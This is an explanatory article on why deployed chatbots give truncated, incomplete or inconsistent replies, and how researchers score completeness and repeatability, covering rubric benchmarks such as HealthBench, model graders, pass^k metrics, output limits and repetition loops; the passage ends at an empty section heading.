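# Incomplete and inconsistent responses from deployed language models

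## What are incomplete and inconsistent responses?

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT put a language model behind a conversational interface. Besides getting facts wrong, chatbots sometimes give answers that are incomplete or inconsistent, in ways like these:

- Someone asks for a summary of a rental contract, and the reply stops halfway through a sentence about the deposit.
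- Someone asks a hotel's chatbot whether dogs are welcome, when breakfast starts and whether there is parking. The reply covers breakfast and parking, ends politely, and leaves out the dogs.
- Someone asks on Monday whether emotional advertising makes people more likely to buy, and the answer is yes. On Tuesday the same question, word for word, gets a no.

A language model can easily give opposite answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from published business research and asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each was true or false. In mid-2025 the model, GPT-5 mini, matched the published finding all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and contradicted it all ten times for 13.9%. For the remaining 13.2%, its answer varied across the ten attempts. Cicek and colleagues concede that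 some of the published findings may be wrong, which would affect the accuracy figures but not the 13.2%.

### Four properties that can fail separately

Completeness is the degree to which a reply covers everything the request asked for or needed. The contract summary is incomplete because of truncation, which means the reply was cut off before the model finished it. The hotel reply is incomplete because of omission, which means it ends normally but leaves something out. Declining to answer does not have to count against a system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the case to a person.

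Logical coherence is freedom from contradiction, within one reply or between replies. Formal logic provides tests for it. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and one that accepts "A implies B" and "B implies C" should accept "A implies C". The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from Macaw, an older question-answering model. Macaw answered yes when asked if a sparrow is a bird and if a bird has feet, but no when asked if a sparrow has feet.

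Repeatability is whether the same request gets materially the same answer each time, even if the wording of the answer differs. Robustness is whether quality holds when a request changes in ways that should not matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of "consistency"; some of the definitions in use contradict one another. Many papers use "semantic consistency" to mean giving the same answer to inputs with the same meaning, which is close to robustness. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" for repeated runs of one task, and their "robustness" also covers broken tools and changed data formats. A paper that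 reports better consistency may therefore have measured contradictions, repeated runs or paraphrases, and it is worth checking which.

In practice, a model can have one of the four properties and lack another. Someone who asks twice for a novel to read on holiday may get two different titles, which is poor repeatability without any contradiction. The yes on Monday and the no on Tuesday show poor repeatability and also contradict each other. Macaw's three answers about sparrows would be just as incoherent if it gave the same ones every time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. Their selections hardly changed from run to run, but some had little or nothing in common with the reference analysis, and some were empty and therefore wholly incomplete.

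A more robust model can be less repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which work through tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They ran each task five times and tried five paraphrases of each instruction. Robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Injected tool failures had little effect on most models' performance, but paraphrasing the instructions still lowered it for some.

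A model can also be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score the repeatability of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. The hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong all ten times would therefore score 1.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often consistent answers to hard questions are wrong, using data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graduate-level science questions with four options each and collected fifty answers per question. In 77% of the results, at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those high-agreement results the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was right slightly more often. GPT-4.1 dates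 from 2025, so the 48% does not indicate the error rates of current models, but the causes of stable errors are less specific to one model. Ding found by shuffling the options that part of the agreement came from their position in the list, and a bias of that kind produces the same answer as consistently as knowledge does. Agreement still correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

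### How a message becomes a reply

Language models of this kind only continue a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a software library for running open models, begins with this point. Developers first train a base model to continue text, using a huge body of it. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add four more questions, since both kinds of text exist. A chat model is a base model trained further on messages between a user and an assistant, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before its visible answer, often in a separate field. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than their non-reasoning counterparts, though reliability improved less than accuracy did.

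The harness is the software between the person and the model. It assembles the model's input, manages its memory and handles its output. The hotel question goes through six steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

1. The guest types the question. It may be ambiguous or lack a detail, and another wording of it may get another result.
2. The harness fetches the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, along with the conversation so far. The model has only what the harness passes on. If the harness trims old messages to save space, or loses them through a bug, the model answers without them. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe one such bug: two requests in the same conversation ran at once, one overwrote the other's addition to the history, and the server reported success for both.
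3. The harness joins all of this into a single sequence by means of the chat template, the fixed markup that tells a model which text is the user's and where its own turn begins and ends. The markup differs between models, even between two chat models with the same base model. With the wrong markup performance drops sharply. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the guest's message instead of answering it, and a plain "hello" is no protection against that.
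4. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. The random choice is one reason why the same question gets different answers. The model's own omissions and contradictions also arise here, since nothing in the cycle checks whether the reply has got round to the dogs.
5. Generation ends. Normally the model produces an end-of-turn token, the special token with which it signals that its reply is finished. If that token comes too soon the reply is too short, and if it never comes the reply runs on until it reaches the output limit, the largest number of tokens the model may produce in one reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists these endings among others. Every successful response from Anthropic's service has a field with the reason for stopping, so a truncated reply counts as a success,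 and a developer's program has to read the field to notice.
6. The interface displays the text, often piece by piece as it arrives. Faults in this stream can lose or scramble output that the model produced correctly.

The guest sees the chatbot's response but not the process that produced it. A sentence cut off by the output limit looks the same as one cut off by a dropped connection. If the chatbot asks again for a name the guest gave ten minutes ago, the model may have failed to use it, or the harness may never have passed it to the model.

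### Person, interface or model

Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh argue in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, a 2025 workshop position paper, that many chatbot errors arise in the interaction between the person, the interface and the model, and that testing the model alone will miss them. In these errors, which they call contextualization errors, the chatbot responds to an intention the person did not have, so its reply can be true but useless.

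A prompt can cause such errors in three ways. Its language may be ambiguous, as when someone asks what a bank is and could mean a river's edge or a financial firm. It may lack necessary information, as when someone asks for the value of z given only that x + y = 36. Or it may leave the person's constraints unstated. For example, a student revising for a history test and a writer planning a free retelling might use the same words to ask for a picture of America's founding fathers but want different pictures.

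The remaining source is on the chatbot's side, and Hopkins and colleagues call it output ambiguity. Random sampling can turn one prompt into several outputs, and different prompts can produce the same output. In their example, one customer is unhappy but too polite to make it obvious and asks for a refund, while another is content and just curious about how refunds work. Both get the same automated questions and answers, although the polite customer should probably reach a human agent. Token limits and safety filters also belong in this category, since either can remove something the person needed.

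Hopkins and colleagues think a test with clear questions and known answers covers only part of what matters. They want evaluators to measure how specific people's prompts are, how a model fills the gaps, and whether an interface helps to resolve ambiguity, for instance by asking people what they meant. Developers may worry that such questions put people off, though having to guess repeatedly at a better prompt could well annoy them more. The paper doesn't settle this. It argues from examples and contains no experiment, so it can't establish what share of chatbot errors fits the description. The category also seems too broad, because it includes replies cut off by a token limit, which don't involve misreading anyone's intention.

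Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, starts from applications in production and sorts fifteen failure modes into three groups. Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is sound. Input and context failures arise before generation, from ambiguous prompts, lost history or conflicting instructions. System and operational failures arise after generation, in the tools, business rules and cost-saving measures around the model. Vinay agrees with Hopkins and colleagues that the model is often wrongly blamed, but the two schemes classify the same failure differently.

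The two schemes differ most clearly on truncation. Hopkins and colleagues classify token limits as output ambiguity, along with random sampling. Vinay treats the loss of earlier messages from a conversation as an input and context failure, but classifies the result as a system and operational failure when an operator trims tokens to save money. Hopkins and colleagues divide ambiguous questions into three categories, while Vinay uses one and adds that the model fails to ask for clarification. Vinay classifies self-contradiction as a reasoning failure, and Hopkins and colleagues give it no category of its own. Different answers to identical requests, such as a yes on Monday and a no on Tuesday, are a clear case of output ambiguity, but none of Vinay's fifteen modes covers them. Vinay discusses this variation separately, as something that evaluators and monitoring tools tend to miss.

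Part of the trouble is that both schemes try to classify a broken-off sentence by cause, when it is a symptom. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by listing the symptoms users observe separately from the underlying faults. It examines 705 failures reported on the public code pages of three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. In 239 of them the software ran but misbehaved, including 46 cases of endless repetition and 19 incomplete responses. Yu and colleagues traced 139 of the 239 to the surrounding software, the hardware or the user's settings, and another 41 to defects in the code that converts text to tokens and handles special tokens.

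Those proportions probably overstate the role of software in everyday chatbot failures. The reports all predate late April 2025 and come from people who run models on their own machines, where there is far more to misconfigure. Someone whose chatbot skips a question about dogs is also unlikely to file a bug report.

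## How are completeness and consistency scored?

To score a reply for completeness, researchers first have to decide what a complete reply would contain. They usually write this down as a rubric, a list of points that a good reply should make, and check the reply against it point by point. The rubric for the hotel question would have three lines, for dogs, breakfast and parking, and the reply that left out the dogs would score two out of three.

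Most rubrics for completeness require graders to use judgement, because a complete answer also covers things the person didn't know to ask about. For example, a parent who asks how to bring down a child's fever also needs to hear which symptoms call for a doctor.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to score replies in medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 rubric criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.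 A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the positive points available.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test with the UK AI Security Institute's software, gives an example of how a reply is scored. A woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin, fears needles and wants to know what to expect. The reply can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It can lose 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that earns every point and loses none scores 22/22. If it didn't address her fear of needles, it would score 16/22, or 73%, and if it also invented clinical information, it would score 8/22, or 36%.

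Each criterion also has a label for the quality it tests. Completeness is the largest group, with 39% of the criteria, followed by accuracy with 33%. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

Completeness and accuracy scores can overlap because missing content can lower both. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench in September 2026 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. The overviews earned 21.6% of the available points for completeness and 54.2% for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and errors accounted for 11%.

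On 413 questions about possible emergencies, the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time, so the 21.6% doesn't mean that they left out four fifths of what people urgently needed. Length also matters, because the overviews averaged 283 words and the physicians had written their rubrics for somewhat longer replies. Rubrics of this kind tend to favour long answers, since an extra point can earn credit and is penalised only if a negative criterion covers it. Format probably also helps explain why doctors who wrote replies without AI scored only 0.13 on HealthBench, against 0.60 for OpenAI's model o3, since doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

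In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses of a chatbot: consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so the scores don't estimate how a model performs in ordinary use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported launch scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, which suggests that the harness can affect scores considerably, though OpenAI designed both the product and the test. Newer models have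 since replaced GPT-5.4. OpenAI was still using both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional in June 2026, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and both assess completeness among other qualities.

### Can a model do the grading?

Grading 48,000 criteria by hand for every new model is impractical, so another language model does it. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o mini on 250 of the conversations and got 0.505 for o3 instead of the published 0.60. On the full set, Inspect Evals exactly matched the published score for GPT-4o but got 0.22 instead of 0.16 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small sample may explain some of the o3 gap, but HealthBench scores are safely comparable only if the same grader produced them.

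Researchers check a grader by having people judge some of the same replies and measuring the agreement. The raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If people judge 90% of the criteria to be met, a grader that always answers "met" will agree with them 90% of the time while missing every unmet criterion.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater answers yes. Agnoli and colleagues, for instance, checked a program that judges whether a web page supports a statement against human judgments. On 100 statements, people answered yes for 67% and the program for 54%. Chance agreement was therefore 0.67 × 0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46, or 51%. Observed agreement was 81%, so kappa was 0.61.

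Studies of rubric grading more often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of met criteria that it marked "met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

By this measure, automatic graders do about as well as physicians. On 3,000 HealthBench examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's agreement with five cancer specialists on 411 criteria was 0.601, compared with 0.625 among the specialists. The grader in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, averaged 0.826 against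 two groups of physicians. But these figures cover all kinds of criteria, not just completeness and consistency, and the physicians in the first two studies disagreed enough that their level of agreement was easy to match.

Models grade completeness much less accurately when they have no physician's list to work from. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Their AUC, the chance that a grader scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance level. Clinicians using these scores to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

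When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their reasons had nothing in common. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said it lacked a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the grader said it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A system that rewrote the answer on the grader's advice would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

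Writing the checklist seems to be harder than checking answers against it. DeLucia and colleagues also had models write their own checklists for questions from practising clinicians, and the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. With the checklists physicians wrote for HealthBench, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93, but they set that result aside because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to decide which answers counted as complete. The strongest grader in the study was GPT-5 mini, from 2025, and current models may do better.

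### Repeated runs

A rubric scores one reply. To score repeatability, researchers also need a rule for combining the scores of several. Suppose a test has T questions, and pₜ is the chance that a model gets question t right on any one run. Three summaries are common:

- Average accuracy is (1/T) Σ pₜ.
- pass@k is (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ], the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ, the chance that every one of k runs succeeds.

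Two models can have the same average but very different values for the other two measures. For example, both models average 90% if Model A answers each question correctly in 90% of attempts, while Model B answers the same 90% of questions correctly every time and the rest incorrectly every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |

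The 59% is 0.9⁵, which assumes the runs are independent. Model A is the better choice if someone can run it five times and pick the right answer, as a programmer can with code that has tests. Model B is safer for a customer-service agent that acts without anyone checking, since the agent's owner can find the questions it fails on and send those to a person. A related score, reliable@k, from a test called IFEval++, uses k differently worded requests instead of k runs.

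When answers get graded rubric scores instead of being marked right or wrong, researchers take the worst score of k runs. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the model answers each of 74 cases ten times. For each case, software draws k of the ten scores at random and keeps the lowest, then averages the results over all cases. If nine answers to a case score 0.8 and one scores 0.2, the average score is 0.74. Half of all draws of five include the bad answer, so worst-of-5 averages 0.5, and worst-of-10 is 0.2. When the scores are only 0 or 1, the same procedure estimates pass^k.

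HealthBench includes a test of this kind. Frontier models doubled their average scores within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a one-third drop in their worst-case performance. Wang and colleagues found larger drops when they collected ten answers to each of their own 60 cases. With all ten answers counted (k = 10), the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by two thirds, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell to about 0.4, from 0.6–0.8 at small k. MedGPT was the most stable model, losing about a third. Staff at Medlinker, the company that owns MedGPT, co-wrote the study, so the ranking needs an independent check.

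Some of the decline is unavoidable. The lowest of ten scores will be below the average for any model whose scores vary at all, and an automatic grader's mistakes add more variation. A worst-of-k figure therefore means little without the value of k and some idea of how consistent the grader is.

### Matching words and matching meaning

To score repeated runs, software has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Comparing their words is exact and takes little compute, but it is a poor guide to meaning. "Dogs are welcome" and "Dogs are not welcome" contradict each other but differ by only one word, while "Yes, bring your spaniel" agrees with the first and shares no words with it. Rubric graders face the same problem, since a reply can meet a criterion through paraphrase or implication, or cover only part of it.

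When replies are free text, a person or a model has to judge whether two whole replies are materially the same. Many studies of repeatability avoid this by restricting the answers. Cicek and colleagues asked for true or false, and Ding used questions with four options. Judging whether two replies match is a looser task than checking whether a reply contains one stated point, so the macro-F1 figures for rubric grading don't measure how well automatic graders would do it. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, guided by some hand-labelled examples, for a similar judgement when they compared the omissions named by graders and clinicians. It called 45.2% of the pairs a partial match, so the level of agreement depends on whether partial matches are counted.

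Fixed options don't fully remove the problem, because a reasoning model may write several paragraphs before it gives its answer, and software then has to find that answer in the text. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five extraction rules on five open models, using a standard multiple-choice test. The strictest rule looked for phrases such as "answer is X" and counted anything else as wrong. It missed answers that gave an option's text instead of its letter, or that put the answer in a box. A looser rule took the last single capital letter in the output, which in one case was the C in a unit of measurement.

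The smallest of three Qwen3 models ranked first under the strict extraction rule, but the middle one ranked first under a more tolerant version. Jo and colleagues then fed each output back to the model with the prompt "Answer:" and scored the short reply. The largest model's score rose from 82.1% under its best extraction rule to 87.1%, and the three models ranked in order of size. In a sample of 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, the regenerated answer matched a human reading of the output far more often than the extracted answer did. The method requires an extra call, and the regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one the model had stated. Some other outputs had no final answer because the model hit the output limit while still reasoning.

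Extraction errors can also make a model's answers look less repeatable than they are. If a model chooses the same correct option twice but writes its letter the first time and its text the second, a strict extraction rule records one success and one failure.

The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customer-service requests, and dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. The models' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their results more closely, because a faulty key makes a model that is confident and right look overconfident.

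### Differences that come from chance

A score can change between runs even when the grading is perfect. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models on three mathematics tests with 20 random seeds each. A random seed is a number that fixes the software's random choices, so a new seed gives a fresh run. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 percentage points, and scores varied most on the two short tests. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one question moves the score by 3.3 points.

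Chance alone would produce variation of about this size. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. Averaging ten runs cuts that to less than 3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

Several teams had reported that extra training improved a small DeepSeek model on AIME'24. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the retrained models under the same conditions, all the gains fell within the range of scores the original model produced across random seeds. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's varying by up to 8% across five computing clusters. The models are small and dated, but a 30-question test like AIME'24 is just as noisy for any model that answers a third of the questions correctly.

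### Reliability apart from average capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should measure an agent's reliability separately from its average success rate, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness: accuracy under disturbances such as faulty tools, divided by accuracy under normal conditions and capped at 1.
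- Predictability: whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Pan and colleagues use the same four groups and add recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

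Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, a set of 165 research and web-browsing tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently, so pass@k was higher than pass^k. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Confidence matched success noticeably better in recent models, but on GAIA confidence became no better at separating successes from failures.

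Part of the flat trend may come from the scoring formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task. A task solved 20% of the time scores 0.36, while one solved half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from 20% to 50% therefore becomes more capable but receives a lower consistency score, which rises again only once it succeeds on more than half of its runs. The measure is also coarse with five runs per task, since one failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. It is also biased upwards, because a task with even odds should score 0 but averages 0.2 over five runs.

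Reporting pass^k beside average accuracy avoids the first of these problems, because pass^k never falls when an agent gets better at a task. Rabanser and colleagues would still want the other metrics, since neither of these measures whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. They add that more autonomous agents need to be more reliable. Someone who reviews a coding assistant's work can catch the 10% it gets wrong, but nobody reviews the refunds that an agent issues on its own.

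## Why do some answers stop too early or never stop?

A reply can score badly for completeness because the model left something out or because generation ended before the reply was finished. Generation can end at an end-of-turn token, at the output limit, or at a stop sequence, which is a string the developer has chosen as a signal to stop.

### Output limits

A model isn't normally given its output limit. The software that runs the model counts the tokens and halts generation at the limit, so the model doesn't shorten its answer or bring it to a close as the limit approaches. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have to switch on a separate setting, such as Anthropic's task budgets, to tell a model its budget.

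The same token limit can cut off most of one model's answers but few of another's. Žatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, asked three systems 250 questions about brands in five industries, five times each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stopped mid-sentence in 83.1% of its answers, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.5% for Perplexity's sonar-pro.

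Žatuchin's 2.2% for GPT-5.2 excludes 136 empty replies out of 1,250. Including them raises the share of incomplete replies to 12.8%. The empty replies came from only 43 of the 250 questions, and GPT-5.2 returned nothing on all five attempts at 13 of them. The 43 questions seem to call for long answers. When GPT-5.2 did answer them, its median reply was 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 for the other questions.

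Žatuchin also reports that 70.8% of Gemini's stored answers to questions about company reputations were incomplete, with a median length of 104 characters. A storage defect had lost the rest of the text, so this figure isn't evidence about the model or its output limit.

The same token limit also allows less text in some languages than in others. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models with questions in English and Norwegian, asking for answers in either language. The limit was 1,000 tokens for three of the models and 2,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on its default settings. When question and answer were both in Norwegian, the answers had 20% fewer words than when both were in English, but 31% more tokens, because the software that splits text into tokens breaks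 Norwegian words into more pieces. At those ratios, 1,000 tokens hold about 700 words of English but only about 430 of Norwegian.

Nguyen and colleagues found 110 replies without final punctuation, a sign of truncation, and 76 of them were in Norwegian. The rate was 17% when both question and answer were in Norwegian and 4% when both were in English. When the models had to answer an English question in Norwegian, they wrote much shorter replies and the rate was only 5%, so answering in Norwegian mattered mainly when the answer was also long.

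### Reasoning that uses up the limit

A reasoning model's intermediate reasoning usually counts towards the output limit, even if the person never sees it. The reply is complete only if the reasoning and the visible answer together fit within that limit. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens and the model spends 900 on reasoning. That leaves 124 tokens, or roughly 90 English words, so a 300-word summary of a rental contract would stop less than a third of the way through. If the reasoning takes all 1,024 tokens, the person gets an empty reply. This may explain GPT-5.2's 136 empty replies.

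Even short factual questions can trigger enough reasoning to exhaust a model's token limit. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who had invented or discovered things such as the radio. The limit was 1,500 tokens, about twice the length of an average answer in the study. With reasoning on, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 often ran out of tokens before finishing and completed only about 23% of its answers. With reasoning off and the same limit, it completed about 95%.

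MiniMax-M2.7 had a milder version of the problem. Its completion rate rose from about 80% to 99% after Guey and colleagues turned reasoning off and doubled the limit to 3,000 tokens, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Turning reasoning off suits questions like these but lowers accuracy on harder tasks. Guey and colleagues recommend checking each model's completion rate on a few prompts before a large study, since the default settings can cut answers short without warning.

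### Replies that end too soon

A model can choose the end-of-turn token at any step, so even a small error in that token's probability adds up over a long reply. If the token had a one-in-a-thousand chance at every step where it didn't belong, about half of replies meant to run 700 tokens would end early. Software often reduces this risk by choosing only among the most probable tokens. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) sampled from three families of open models, considering only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. A reply could end only if the end-of-turn token was among those 100 and was then drawn at random.

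Base models are particularly prone to stopping early because they have learned to continue documents rather than answer people. Cheng and colleagues gave base models programming prompts that ended with three backticks, the delimiter that closes a block of code. The models frequently returned nothing, probably because they treated the backticks as the end of the document. Cheng and colleagues had to delete the backticks to get any code.

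They call this and similar cases "completion traps". Another prompt described Clara, a student struggling to balance a job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added a question about how Clara could decide what to do, and the base version of Gemma-3-12B added a note on how the solution would be judged. Both continuations fit the text, but neither offers a solution. Few people use a base model as a chatbot, but a chat model can fail in a similar way if the harness leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn.

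Stop sequences can end a reply early without any error by the model. For example, the developer of the hotel's chatbot might choose "Guest:" as a stop sequence to prevent the model from writing the guest's next message. If someone asks for a sample registration form, the reply will end at the first line that begins "Guest:". Developers can avoid most such accidents by choosing strings that are unlikely to occur in an ordinary answer.

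### Replies that never end

The software must also be set to stop at the token that ends a turn. Many chat models have at least two ending tokens, one for the end of a document and one for the end of a turn. If the settings list only the first, the software treats the end-of-turn token as ordinary text and has the model continue. The model may then write the person's next message, answer it, and carry on until it reaches the output limit. Developers can cause the same problem in training by leaving the end-of-turn token out of the example conversations, so that the model never learns to produce it.

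Training on conversations normally teaches a model to stop. For each combination of model and task, Cheng and colleagues generated 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply. Among the base models, Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate, reaching the limit in 4.32% of its replies on programming tasks. Among the chat versions, the highest rate was 0.12%, and in most combinations no reply reached the limit. The one chat model with a reasoning mode ran with that mode off, so these rates don't apply to models that reason at length.

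Reasoning models can run far longer. Gao and colleagues gave several current models 100 hard programming problems, five times each, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in 150 of 500 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna never did. Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 74,000 tokens per problem, compared with 3,300 for Luna.

Many of the Qwen runs that reached the limit had already found a complete solution and were still rechecking it. Others got stuck in a repetition loop. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a reply, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again. Each repetition strengthens the pattern and makes an ending less likely. When Gao and colleagues allowed Qwen3.8-27B 250,000 tokens per run, eight runs became unstable and used all of them without producing any code. One repeated a phrase ending "and one letter?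 no." 7,743 times.

### Detecting truncation

The most direct evidence of truncation is the stop reason, the field in which a service records why generation ended. A reply that ended at the output limit may still contain what the person needed. Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in 150 of its 500 runs, but only 35 of the 500 contained no code.

A normal stop reason doesn't guarantee that a reply is complete. An end-of-turn token counts as a normal ending however early it comes, and some services also report a normal ending when a stop sequence ends the reply. The stop reason also doesn't show whether text went missing afterwards, as happened with Gemini's answers about company reputations.

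Some replies end normally but look broken. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether nine models correctly close code blocks in Markdown, the markup chatbots use for formatting. In one condition, the model had to write a document containing a code example and then show the example's raw Markdown source. Llama-3.1-70B left a code block open in 84% of these replies, even though none had reached the output limit. A program that reads such a reply will treat everything after the unclosed delimiter as code.

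Researchers who haven't recorded stop reasons can look at how each reply ends. Žatuchin ignores trailing spaces and formatting marks, then counts a reply as complete if its last character closes a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row, or is an emoji. This test misses replies that break off after a full stop. It also wrongly flags complete replies that end without punctuation, as many bulleted lists do.

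Small changes to the rule can greatly change the share of replies counted as incomplete. Žatuchin also tried a stricter version that counts replies ending in a colon or a formatting mark as incomplete. This raised the share from 83.1% to 88.2% for Gemini's answers about industries, and from 9.2% to 39.4% for its answers about Christmas gifts.

GPT-5.2's results suggest that even the more lenient test gives some false alarms. On the questions about company reputations, GPT-5.2 had a limit of 16,384 tokens and its median answer was 1,894 characters, so few answers can have come near it. Even so, 2.2% of its answers failed the test, the same share as under the 1,024-token limit.

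The Norwegian figures probably include false alarms too. Nguyen and colleagues didn't record stop reasons, so missing punctuation is the only evidence for all 110 cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for 21 of them, although its limit was 2,000 tokens and its English answers to English questions averaged only 171 words. The cases are still concentrated in long Norwegian answers, which fits the explanation that those answers ran out of tokens, but the exact rates are uncertain.

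### What happens when researchers discard truncated replies

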